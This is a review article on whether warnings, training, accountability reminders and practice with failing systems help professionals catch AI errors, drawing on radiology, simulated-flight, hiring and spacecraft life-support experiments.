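# Training professionals to detect AI errors: which interventions work

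## What it means to catch an AI error, and how it is measured

Many professionals now work with AI systems that propose an answer and leave the decision to them. A radiologist sees a suggested category beside a scan, a probation officer sees a risk score, and an accountant sees a proposed ledger entry. This is only a safeguard if the person notices when the proposal is wrong, and people often don't. Employers, regulators and researchers have tried warnings, courses, practice sessions, on-screen explanations and compulsory checks. Experiments can test whether any of these leads people to reject more wrong outputs without also rejecting too many right ones, but the results depend a good deal on what the experimenters count.

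### The vocabulary

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of doing one's own checking. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, aviation researchers described it first and medical researchers later documented it in clinical software. It leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation from the system. For example, a hospital pharmacist might dispense a dose that is too high for a patient with failing kidneys because the prescription-checking software proposed it. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. The same pharmacist might overlook a dangerous interaction between two prescribed drugs because the software raised no alert.

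Complacency means checking the system less than the task requires, whether or not an error follows. A pharmacist who has stopped opening patient records on busy afternoons is complacent even in a week when every dose the software proposes is correct. The pharmacist is skipping verification, which means checking an output against evidence that does not come from the system, such as the blood results themselves rather than the software's summary of them.

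Overreliance is accepting AI outputs that are wrong, such as the excessive dose, or the missing alert if silence counts as an output. Under-reliance is rejecting AI outputs that are right, as when the pharmacist dismisses a correct allergy alert because the last ten were false alarms.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the older research, concluded that complacency arises when several tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. The review also concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. However, most of the interventions that employers now buy aim to reduce the bias, which is a less strict standard than preventing it.

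### How often professionals follow wrong advice

The best-known measurement in a skilled profession comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, the standard scale doctors use to describe breast findings and decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the system credibility, but the researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

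| Radiologists | Number | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced readers averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). They still gave the wrong category more often than the right one when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

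These figures do not estimate what happens in a screening clinic. The researchers simulated the AI suggestions instead of using a real system. As Sánchez points out, 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the readings. The 60-point gap among inexperienced readers is between readings with a right suggestion and readings with a wrong one, so it combines the harm from bad advice with whatever help the good advice gave.

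*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* does include readings without AI. Nine readers assessed 20 scans of brain arteries twice, once with AI marks and once without, and some of the marks pointed to aneurysms that did not exist. On those scans, inexperienced readers gave a rating of "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without the marks and in 7 of 30 with them. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Experience protected readers much more here than in the mammography experiment, though with 30 readings per group the difference may be due to chance.

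Both experiments mostly concern commission errors. For omission errors, Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. With the AI, they also made fewer and shorter fixations on those cases, according to AuntMinnie's trade-press report *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The study therefore recorded both complacency, in the reduced viewing, and omission errors, in the missed cancers. The sample was small and the researchers had deliberately filled the test set with errors, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

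Wrong advice from a human may mislead people about as much as wrong advice from an AI. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it to either an AI system or a human expert. Diagnostic accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

### More checking, more errors caught, better decisions

A hospital trains its staff to catch AI errors so that fewer patients are harmed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) likewise presents a framework in which people monitor a system and intervene when necessary, and oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely and less severe. The paper adds that human oversight can also introduce errors. Studies of training often measure an earlier step in this process, and improvement there does not necessarily reduce harm.

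Checking is the easiest to record, through time spent, documents opened or eye movements, but the hardest to interpret. The mammography readers in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues became faster during the session, which could reflect growing familiarity with the interface or declining attention, and reading times alone cannot distinguish between the two. A person can also check at length and still miss a mistake because they don't know enough to recognise it.

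A professional who catches an AI error may still act on it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with breast imaging residents, scored the BI-RADS category and the recommended treatment separately. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong but the resident chose the correct category, the resident still changed the clinical recommendation to match the wrong estimate in 19.4% of cases. The reverse, a wrong category with the right recommendation, occurred in 4.3% of evaluations. Scoring only the categories would have missed the first group's wrong recommendations.

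Better decisions require one more count, which is the number of right outputs that people throw away while hunting for wrong ones.

### The arithmetic of a net gain

Let *e* be the share of AI outputs that are wrong. The detection rate *h* is the share of wrong outputs that the person rejects or corrects. The false rejection rate *f* is the share of right outputs that the person rejects. Assume for now that the person fixes every wrong output they reject, and that every right output they reject turns into an error. Then:

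**final error = e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f**

The first term counts wrong outputs that slip through and the second counts right outputs that the person spoils.

Suppose an AI system is wrong in 10% of cases, and a training course raises the detection rate from 30% to 60% but also raises the false rejection rate from 2% to 6%. Of 1,000 outputs, 100 are wrong and 900 are right. Before the course, staff miss 70 wrong outputs and reject 18 right ones, for a total of 88 mistakes (8.8%). After it, they miss 40 wrong outputs and reject 54 right ones, for a total of 94 (9.4%). The detection rate alone would make the course look like a success, even though staff make slightly more mistakes overall.

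The condition for a net gain follows by subtraction. Write Δh and Δf for the changes in the two rates. The final error changes by −e·Δh + (1 − e)·Δf, and it falls only if

**e·Δh > (1 − e)·Δf**

When *e* is 10%, right outputs outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so detection has to rise by more than nine percentage points for each point that false rejection rises. The course in the example raised detection by 30 points and false rejection by 4, so detection needed to rise by more than 36 points.

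The same course would reduce final errors if the AI were wrong more than about 11.8% of the time. At the 30% error rate used in the mammography experiment, it would cut the final error rate by more than six percentage points. Experimenters tend to use high error rates because they need enough wrong outputs to measure detection. An intervention that mainly makes people suspicious can therefore reduce errors in an experiment but increase them with an AI that is wrong 2% of the time. At that rate, detection must rise by more than 49 percentage points to offset each one-point rise in false rejections.

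If a missed error does *k* times as much harm as a false rejection, the condition becomes k·e·Δh > (1 − e)·Δf, and in the example any *k* above 1.2 makes the course worthwhile. When a missed error means a lethal dose and a false rejection means a phone call to the ward, *k* easily exceeds 1.2. But false rejections can also do serious harm, since a doctor who rejects a correct cancer flag misses a cancer, as does one who accepts a wrong all-clear.

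The two assumptions behind the formula hold exactly in a yes-or-no task, where rejecting one answer means giving the other, but they are too simple for other tasks. A radiologist may reject a wrong category and choose another wrong one, so detection helps less than the formula implies. A lawyer who distrusts a correct summary may read the full document and reach the same conclusion, and so lose an hour but make no error. Studies that report only *h* and *f* omit these outcomes.

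In the figures from Dratsch and colleagues, a radiologist who chose the wrong category when the AI's suggestion was correct had rejected a correct suggestion, so the false rejection rate was about 18% to 20% in all three groups. If those rates held across the 28 correct suggestions in the test set, the inexperienced readers got about 62% of the 40 mammograms right, and the very experienced readers about 71%. Copying every suggestion would have given 70%. The inexperienced readers relied on the AI too much in some cases and too little in others, so encouraging them to trust it more in general, or less, would have corrected only one of these problems.

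### Telling right from wrong, or just rejecting more

The two rates tend to rise together, since a person who becomes more wary rejects more outputs, both right and wrong. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats the task as a problem of signal detection, the psychological study of how people pick out a signal from noise. This approach measures discrimination (d′), which is how well a person tells wrong outputs from right ones, separately from response bias, which is how ready the person is to reject (or accept) an output regardless of its quality. A warning that "the system makes mistakes" could shift the bias without changing discrimination. Teaching someone which cases the system gets wrong should, if it works, improve discrimination.

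Better discrimination does not guarantee better decisions. Discrimination is measured by d′, the difference between the two rates after each is converted to a score on the normal curve. In the training example, d′ rises from about 1.5 to 1.8, so the staff did become better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones. But they also became readier to reject any output, and because nine in ten outputs were correct, the extra false rejections outweighed the extra errors caught.

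### How researchers measure reliance

To learn whether advice changed someone's mind, one has to know what they thought beforehand. Most experiments therefore use two steps: the person records an answer, sees the AI's answer and then gives a final one. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this design in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. When the two first answers differ and one of them is right, there are four possible outcomes, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out:

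| Person's first answer | AI's answer | Person keeps own answer | Person switches to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance (under-reliance) | Correct AI reliance |

Two summary measures come from this table. Relative self-reliance is the share of upper-row cases in which the person kept their initial answer, and relative AI reliance is the share of lower-row cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer. They correspond to *h* and 1 − *f*, respectively, but only for cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed. When both start with the same answer, the outcome doesn't show whether the person relied on the AI.

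That restriction changes the numbers a great deal. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. After an initial disagreement, people rejected wrong advice in 80% of cases and adopted right advice in only 34%. This looks like the opposite of automation bias, because people kept their own view whether or not it was correct. But these figures leave out cases where the person and the AI made the same error. The AI was wrong in about 23% of all cases. The person had started out right in 13% and wrong in the other 10% or so, where no disagreement prompted a second look. If those cases count as missed, the detection rate falls from 80% to roughly 45%, so two trials may report these different rates for the same behaviour. The false rejection rate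 also falls, from 66% of right advice after a disagreement to about 18% of all right advice. These conversions are approximate because the inputs are averages over ten datasets.

Simpler measures are common but less informative. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people switched to its answer. Agreement rises whether people follow good advice or bad advice. Accuracy can rise because people defer to a system that is usually right, but deferring does not protect against its errors. Questionnaires about trust are even weaker evidence, because people can express high trust in a system just because it tends to agree with them. For numerical estimates, which people can partly adopt rather than accept or reject, researchers can use the weight of advice,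 which is how far people move from their first figure towards the AI's. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) identifies it as the only common measure that extends to such tasks.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) notes in its survey of earlier work that having to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, as the two-step design requires, can itself reduce overreliance. Such experiments may therefore understate how often people follow wrong advice in an ordinary workplace, where the suggestion is already on the screen when they open the file. In 20 of the 22 studies reviewed by Raees and Papangelis, the participants were novices, typically members of the public or online crowd workers, so evidence on working professionals is much scarcer than the volume of research would suggest.

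### What the interventions try to change

After the mammography experiment, Dratsch proposed showing users how confident the system is, teaching them how it reasons and making them feel accountable for their own decisions, RSNA reported. The experiment had not tested any of these safeguards. They and the other interventions in use address different weaknesses. Some supply knowledge, some try to build a habit, some add information at the moment of decision, and some change the procedure so that less depends on what the person remembers to do.

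| Intervention | What it consists of | What it tries to change |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A statement that the system makes mistakes | Knowledge that errors occur |
| Practice with a failing system | Exercises in which the system gives wrong outputs or misses problems | Habit of checking |
| Lessons on failure patterns | Teaching about describable types of case on which a model is wrong unusually often | Knowledge of where errors occur |
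| AI literacy training | General teaching about what AI systems do, how to use them and how to judge their output | General knowledge |
| Explanations and confidence signals | Reasons or a probability beside the AI's answer | Information at the moment of decision |
| Cognitive forcing function | A step in the work that makes the person reason before accepting an answer | Procedure |
| Checking duty set by rule | A requirement from a court, regulator or employer to verify outputs | Procedure and accountability |

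## Telling people that the system makes mistakes: simulated flights and hiring

The simplest intervention is to tell people that the system can be wrong. In the 1990s the psychologist Linda Skitka tested several forms of this message on students flying a simulated aircraft, in a research programme with NASA. Her NASA report, *Automation*, starts with an experiment in which participants had only a general warning.

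Eighty students each flew eight short flights on a computer. They used a joystick to stay on a moving target, pressed buttons as their aircraft passed markers on a map, and watched a set of gauges for readings in the red zone. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The experimenters warned the students that the aid could make both kinds of error, and told them that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

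Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directives, although the gauge or map that contradicted each directive was on the same screen.

These students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing on average that about 82% of its directives were correct when the true figure was 94%, but they still did not check the directives enough. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility also tended to follow more of its wrong directives (a correlation of 0.66). Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

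### What the crew experiment added to a warning

Skitka's second experiment gave 144 students the same task over four flights. Ninety-six worked in pairs and 48 worked alone, which made 48 crews of each kind. Each crew faced six unannounced events and six wrong directives, so it had six chances to make each type of error. Every crew heard that the aid was quite reliable but sometimes wrong. The experiment therefore tested what else might help people who had already been warned, rather than comparing a warning with no warning.

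The first addition was training, which came in three versions. The last column of the table shows the detection rate for wrong directives, calculated from the commission errors.

| Training | What the experimenters told the crew | Commission errors (out of 6) | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | You can check the aid's directives against the gauges and map | 3.84 | 36% |
| Must verify | You must check every directive | 3.31 | 45% |
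| Taught about automation bias | People tend to over-rely on such aids and make omission and commission errors; here is how to prevent them; you must check every directive | 2.59 | 57% |

The experimenters also showed half the crews the word "Verify" beside every directive. The third variable was whether a second crew member was present.

Skitka reports that the group taught about automation bias made significantly fewer commission errors than either of the other groups, while the "Verify" prompt and the second person had no effect on these errors. None of the three significantly changed the number of omission errors, and crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events.

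The crews that learned about automation bias were also ordered to verify everything, so their result reflects both. Comparing them with the "must verify" crews shows what the explanation added, but the evidence for a difference is weaker than Skitka's report suggests. Skitka gives F = 12.80 for the three trainings (F compares the differences between groups with the variation inside them). However, the reported averages and standard deviations imply an F of only about 3.8, assuming an even split of 32 crews per training. On that figure, the taught crews still did better than the crews with normal training by the usual statistical standard, but their lead over the "must verify" crews could be due to chance.

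Skitka did not report how often each group rejected correct directives, so the net effect of the teaching is unknown. The detection rate was about 21 percentage points higher than with normal training. If 6% of directives were wrong, as in the first experiment, and missed errors and false rejections count equally, the teaching would have reduced total errors only if the false rejection rate rose by less than about 1.3 points. Such a small rise is plausible in this task, since participants could check a directive by glancing at an accurate gauge. It is less plausible for a professional who has to search through a patient's history or a set of contracts and may still be unsure afterward.

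The failure to reduce omission errors makes sense because nothing on the screen prompts a student to check when the aid misses an event. The student has to keep scanning the gauges and the map while steering with the joystick. A wrong directive at least draws attention to an event, and a student who remembers the lesson can look at the gauge before pressing the button. The "Verify" prompt could hardly have helped with omissions because it appeared only alongside a directive. The lesson on automation bias did tell students to monitor the instruments even when the aid gave no directive, but it didn't increase the attention they had available for doing so.

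The published accounts of this research disagree about whether training reduced omission errors. An early conference abstract says that these errors fell. The NASA report found no significant effect on them, and the journal article, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Automation bias and errors* (2000), says that training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. The report and the article are later and fuller than the abstract, so they are safer to cite.

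### A second person as a safeguard

Many organisations have a second person check unreliable work. In the crew experiment, however, pairs did not make far fewer omission errors than students working alone, and they were just as likely to follow wrong directives. If two people each missed 31% of unannounced events, the average in the experiment, and did so independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time.

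One possible reason is social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort as part of a group. Skitka cites a 1989 study by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. The two crew members' lapses may also have been related, because both had the same aid, and when it gave no alert, both had the same reason to stop looking.

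The design may also have made the second person less useful than a real colleague. The co-pilots had to work through 75 two-digit multiplication problems while they monitored the instruments, and only the pilot could respond to events, so a co-pilot who noticed an error had to tell the pilot in time. But second reviewers in hospitals and offices usually have other work too.

NASA Ames Research Center ran a parallel simulation with professional pilots in two-person crews. According to Skitka, these crews also showed automation bias, so neither professional experience nor a second pilot eliminated it. The simulation can't show whether a second pilot reduced errors, because no pilots flew alone for comparison.

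### Accountability, assigned and felt

If people check less because they feel the system has taken over responsibility, making them answerable for the result might lead them to check more. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes two simulated-flight studies of this idea, one with students and one with commercial pilots. In both, participants who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were significantly more likely to check that it was correct, and made significantly fewer errors, than those who did not feel accountable.

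This compares people who already differed in how accountable they felt, so it doesn't show that an employer can create the feeling. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried to create it in pilots of glass cockpits (flight decks with computerised displays), the accountability demands they imposed had no significant effect on performance. The difference appeared only afterwards, when they separated the pilots who reported an internal sense of accountability from those who did not. Pilots who feel accountable may be more careful in general, in which case the feeling would accompany good checking without causing it.

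Imposed accountability has worked better with students. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) cite a flight simulation in which people showed less automation bias when the experimenters made them responsible for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. They also cite research in which people performed better when they were responsible for how they made decisions, but not when they were responsible for the outcome. The 1996 result fits this pattern, since the participants who did better felt accountable for how they worked with the automation.

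Students and pilots may have responded differently because pilots already had obligations that students in a laboratory lacked. Commercial pilots are licensed and inspected, and they know that passengers' lives are at stake, so an experimenter's request to justify some decisions adds little. If this is right, the student results overstate how much a hospital or law firm would gain by reminding its staff that they are responsible.

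### The hiring experiment

Kupfer and colleagues tested both the warning and the reminder of responsibility on a task closer to office work: reviewing software's ratings of job applicants. The EU AI Act classifies such software as high-risk and requires human oversight of it. The researchers wanted to know whether a short instruction would lead people to examine the ratings instead of approving them.

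They analysed the choices of 93 people at the University of Graz in Austria. Ninety per cent were full-time students, mostly of psychology, and only ten people had any experience in human resources. Each participant used a dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for each of two posts, a head of marketing and a branch manager for a psychosocial facility. They had up to ten minutes per post. The first screen listed the applicants with their ratings, and further pages showed each person's qualifications, work history and personality traits. The deepest level contained a transcript of the applicant's conversation with a chatbot.

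For each post, the researchers planted three errors in the ratings. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could discover these errors only on the applicants' own pages, not on the first screen.

The experiment crossed three instructions with two displays (a 3 × 2 design). All participants read a general description of the dashboard, and one group read nothing else. A second group also read that an AI had produced the ratings, that similar systems had made errors, and that it was essential to check all the relevant information before deciding. The third group instead read about Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing. These participants also read that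 they were obliged to verify the ratings, were responsible for the decision, and would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards. The displays showed either a single matching score for each applicant or separate ratings for education, abilities and personality.

| Average per participant | General information | Information about errors | Information about responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
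| Detailed applicant pages opened, first post | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detailed applicant pages opened, second post | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Chatbot transcript pages opened, second post | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Right applicants chosen out of 5, first post | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Right applicants chosen out of 5, second post | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Self-rated decision quality, 1 to 5 | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

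The warning about errors increased some kinds of checking. Warned participants opened significantly more detailed pages for the first post, and used the chatbot transcripts significantly more for the second, than participants given only general information. They also rated their own decisions significantly higher, but they did not choose significantly more of the right applicants for either post.

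The increase in checking was also uneven. Kupfer and colleagues describe a tendency towards more checking on all measures, but by their own figures, warned participants spent less time on the applicants' main overview pages than the group with general information did (121 seconds against 234 for the first post, and 244 against 285 for the second). The significant increases for the second post were all in the chatbot transcripts, which didn't contain the planted errors. A general warning prompts people to check more but doesn't show them where to look, so some of the extra effort goes to the wrong place.

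The experiment does not rule out that the warning can improve decisions. All groups chose more than four of the five right applicants on average, which left little room for improvement. Across all participants, those who opened more detailed pages chose better (the correlation was 0.49 for the first post and 0.34 for the second). If opening pages caused the better choices, the extra pages the warned group opened for the first post should have raised its average by about 0.25 right applicants. The observed gap was 0.29, close to that estimate, but some 30 people in each group were too few to distinguish a gap of that size from chance. For the second post, the warned group did slightly worse than the group with general information, so the data are not firm evidence that the warning improves decisions or that it doesn't.

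The rise in self-rated quality is hard to interpret. Two of the four questions behind it asked whether participants had chosen the most suitable people. The other two asked whether they had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the ratings without checking, and people who had just opened more pages would score higher on those. If some of the rise was real confidence, the warning made people surer of decisions that were no better. An employer who evaluated the warning with a feedback form would count that as success.

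The reminder of responsibility had no significant effect on checking, choices or self-ratings. Participants did seem to notice it, since those who received it agreed more strongly than the others that they had checked the ratings because they felt legally responsible. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that the text may have stressed the outcome over the process, and that all three groups may have felt responsible because people in experiments expect to be evaluated anyway. The first explanation is only partly convincing, because the text also told participants that they would have to explain their reasoning. The text mainly added an obligation to verify, and the order to verify in the crew experiment did not significantly reduce errors either.

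The type of display made no difference to the quality of decisions. Participants who saw a single matching score spent less time on the first screen but checked the applicants' pages as much as the others did.

### Disclaimers on language-model output

Chatbots have made general warnings far more common. ChatGPT, for example, has displayed a notice that it can make mistakes. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed the research on how people handle plausible but false answers from such systems. They found that general warnings are among the easiest interventions for an organisation to deploy but have the weakest and most mixed effects.

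The most direct test in the review is a randomised trial by Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in which medical students used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses. Some saw the standard "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warning and others saw none. The warning did not change how the students used the chatbot's advice.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) tested three interventions on 400 people who solved logic problems from a law school admission test or estimated quantities from images. The first was a disclaimer that stayed on the screen, the second highlighted the words about which the model was least certain, and the third gave advice that implied the answer without stating it. According to Blanchard and colleagues, each intervention reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the experiment, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance, which means accepting good advice while rejecting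 bad advice. Some participants even became more confident after wrongly relying on the model or wrongly ignoring it. In the terms of signal detection, the reduction in overreliance looks like a shift in response bias with little or no gain in discrimination.

In a third study, Spearing and colleagues (2025) discredited AI as a source of information before showing people misinformation that an AI had written. People's general trust in AI fell, but the misinformation influenced their reasoning as much as before. The students in Skitka's first experiment similarly underestimated the aid's accuracy but still followed its wrong directives.

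People might ignore a warning they believe because it applies equally to every answer, so they can only obey it fully by checking everything. If 2% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, a user has to check about 50 of them to find one error, which can take more time than the chatbot saves. Blanchard and colleagues add that the organisation that posts the warning often also markets the system as reliable or already vetted, which encourages users to treat its answers as checked. They found more promise in telling users where a system tends to fail, though they describe the evidence for this as limited.

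### Whether training can prevent automation bias

Parasuraman and Manzey conclude in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Taken literally, that conclusion is supported by these experiments, since no warning, order or reminder came close to eliminating the bias. Even the crews that learned about automation bias in Skitka's experiment followed 43% of the wrong directives, with accurate instruments in front of them.

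The same crews followed about a third fewer wrong directives than crews with normal training, so the conclusion is wrong if it is read to mean that training achieves nothing. For a hospital or an airline, a reduction of that size could be well worth a short lesson, provided that staff did not also start rejecting many correct outputs. The claim that training achieves nothing fits omission errors much better, since neither the lesson nor anything else in the crew experiment reduced them. An employer worried mainly about problems the software fails to flag has little reason to expect much from a briefing.

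Parasuraman and Manzey attribute automation bias partly to attention, which helps explain why the results differed for the two types of error. An instruction can change what people do once they are looking at an output, but it can't free them from the other tasks that compete for their attention. Participants in the hiring experiment had fewer demands on their attention because they had one task and could open any page they liked, and the warning did increase checking. Kupfer and colleagues acknowledge that real recruiters work under more pressure, and they expect automation bias to be more common in those conditions.

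All these experiments also measured behaviour soon after the instruction, so they do not show whether a lesson lasts through months in which the system is almost always right. Kupfer and colleagues recommend repeating the warning regularly, and note that experiencing a system's failures can change people's behaviour more than hearing about them. The crew experiment gives some reason to doubt that repetition helps, because the "Verify" prompt repeated the message with every directive and had no effect.

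## Practising with a system that fails: the life-support simulations

Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested whether experiencing a few failures in training does more than hearing about them. They asked engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system with the help of a diagnostic aid that was nearly always right. All the students were warned that the aid could fail, but only some experienced failures in training, so the experiments show what practice adds to a warning.

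### The task

The simulation, AutoCAMS, keeps the oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, temperature and pressure of a space cabin within set limits. It runs by itself until a fault occurs, such as a leaking valve or an inaccurate sensor. The student then has to work out what broke, order the right repair, and control the affected subsystem by hand for the 60 seconds the repair takes.

When the aid detects a fault, it turns on an alarm, displays a diagnosis and lists the actions to take. The student acknowledges the alarm and carries out the actions. If the diagnosis is wrong, these actions do not fix the fault.

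Students can check the aid against tank levels, flow rates and a graph of the last four minutes. Each reading stays hidden until the student clicks on it and disappears after ten seconds, so the computer's log shows what each student looked at and when. The students also have to write down one gas level every minute and click on a symbol that appears at unpredictable moments, so checking competes with other work.

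The aid can miss a fault, which can lead to an omission error, or give a false diagnosis, which can lead to a commission error.

### Practising missed alarms

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), trained 24 students and excluded one who did not follow the procedure. The students first learned to find and repair faults without the diagnostic aid in a four-hour session. On another day they learned to use the aid in three 20-minute units that contained ten faults. The experimenters told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it.

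For half the students, the aid missed two of the ten training faults. These students wrote down every fault they noticed, and after each unit the experimenter told them how well they had detected the faults. For the other half, the aid worked perfectly throughout training. Because the first group had both aid failures and feedback, the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a false diagnosis for the fourteenth.

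| | Warning only | Warning and practice with missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Omission errors at the first missed alarm | 80% | 18.2% |
| Omission errors at the second missed alarm | 22.2% | 18.2% |

The percentages for the first missed alarm correspond to 8 of 10 students and 2 of 11. The sample is small, but a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The gap is also a reduction in omission errors, which nothing in Skitka's crew experiment achieved, including the lesson on automation bias.

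By the second missed alarm, the students who had only heard the warning did about as well as the practice group. Experiencing one failure during the test seems to have taught them what the practice group had learned in training. The benefit of the training was that the first failure happened in a session where nothing depended on it, whereas the first missed alarm in a hospital involves a patient. The second miss came only three faults after the first, so the experiment does not show how long either group would have stayed alert.

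The practice did not help students catch the other kind of error, a false diagnosis. Both groups opened about 60% of the readings relevant to checking a diagnosis, and 74% of all students followed the false diagnosis at the end, with almost no difference between the groups. On the first nine faults, the students who later caught the false diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who accepted it.

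### Each kind of failure needs its own practice

Bahner and colleagues designed this experiment to complement one that Manzey, Bahner and Hueper reported in 2006, in which the aid gave false diagnoses during training. Students who had seen these errors cross-checked the aid's later diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only heard a warning, but they did not open more readings while the aid was reporting no fault. The 2006 team had not planned this second comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the 2008 result, which tested a prediction.

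In both experiments the students learned to distrust the function that had failed and kept trusting the other one. Bahner and colleagues regard this as desirable in principle, because an aid with a poor alarm may still diagnose well, and a user who distrusts all of it loses some of its value. A training course therefore has to include a failure of every function that matters. A pharmacist who has practised rejecting wrong doses may be no quicker to notice a drug interaction that the software never flagged, and a lawyer who has practised spotting invented cases may not look for the real case that a chatbot left out. No pharmacists or lawyers took part in these experiments, but a training provider that expects one kind of practice to carry over to another should have to show that it does.

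*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which Manzey co-wrote, concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency. The Berlin experiments also qualify that conclusion. Practice with a flawless aid left most students unprepared for the first missed alarm, but practice with an aid that sometimes failed made a large difference. Many workplace training sessions are closer to practice with a flawless aid, since vendors demonstrating a product usually pick examples that work.

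### A first failure and a second one

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, studied how the effect of a failure develops over time. In their second experiment, 88 engineering students used a version of the aid that carried out the whole repair once the student confirmed its diagnosis. All of them had been told that the aid was reliable but imperfect, and that they should check it. Each student's session ended with a false diagnosis. This was the first false diagnosis for half of the students, while the other half had already met one at the start of the session. Either five or 20 correct diagnoses came just before the final false one.

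| Students who followed the final false diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier false diagnosis | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier false diagnosis | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, 20% of students without an earlier failure followed the false diagnosis, against 4.5% of students with one. Manzey and colleagues report this difference as significant (p < 0.03), but there were only 11 errors in total. An exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives p at about 0.05. Nearly all of the difference comes from the short sessions. After 20 correct diagnoses, 3 students without an earlier failure and 2 with one followed the false diagnosis, so the protection may have faded within two hours, or the numbers may be too small to show it.

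The results for checking were more encouraging. In the long sessions, students who had met an early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others. The gap lasted through all four half-hour blocks, and the more thorough students did not take significantly longer. Their trust in the aid dropped sharply after the failure, then recovered slowly as the aid kept giving correct diagnoses. An employer relying on a trust questionnaire would have concluded that the lesson was wearing off, although the students were still checking as carefully as before.

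An early failure raised the detection rate for the final false diagnosis from about 80% to 95%. If an aid is wrong 2% of the time, and missed errors and false rejections do equal harm, a 16-point rise in detection produces a net gain only if the false rejection rate rises by less than about a third of a point. Manzey and colleagues do not give false rejection rates for this experiment. In their first experiment, however, students with an aid ordered the right repair for nearly 100% of the faults that it diagnosed correctly, so they almost never rejected a correct diagnosis. They could be this accurate because the readings usually showed whether the diagnosis was right, as the gauges did in Skitka's flight simulation.

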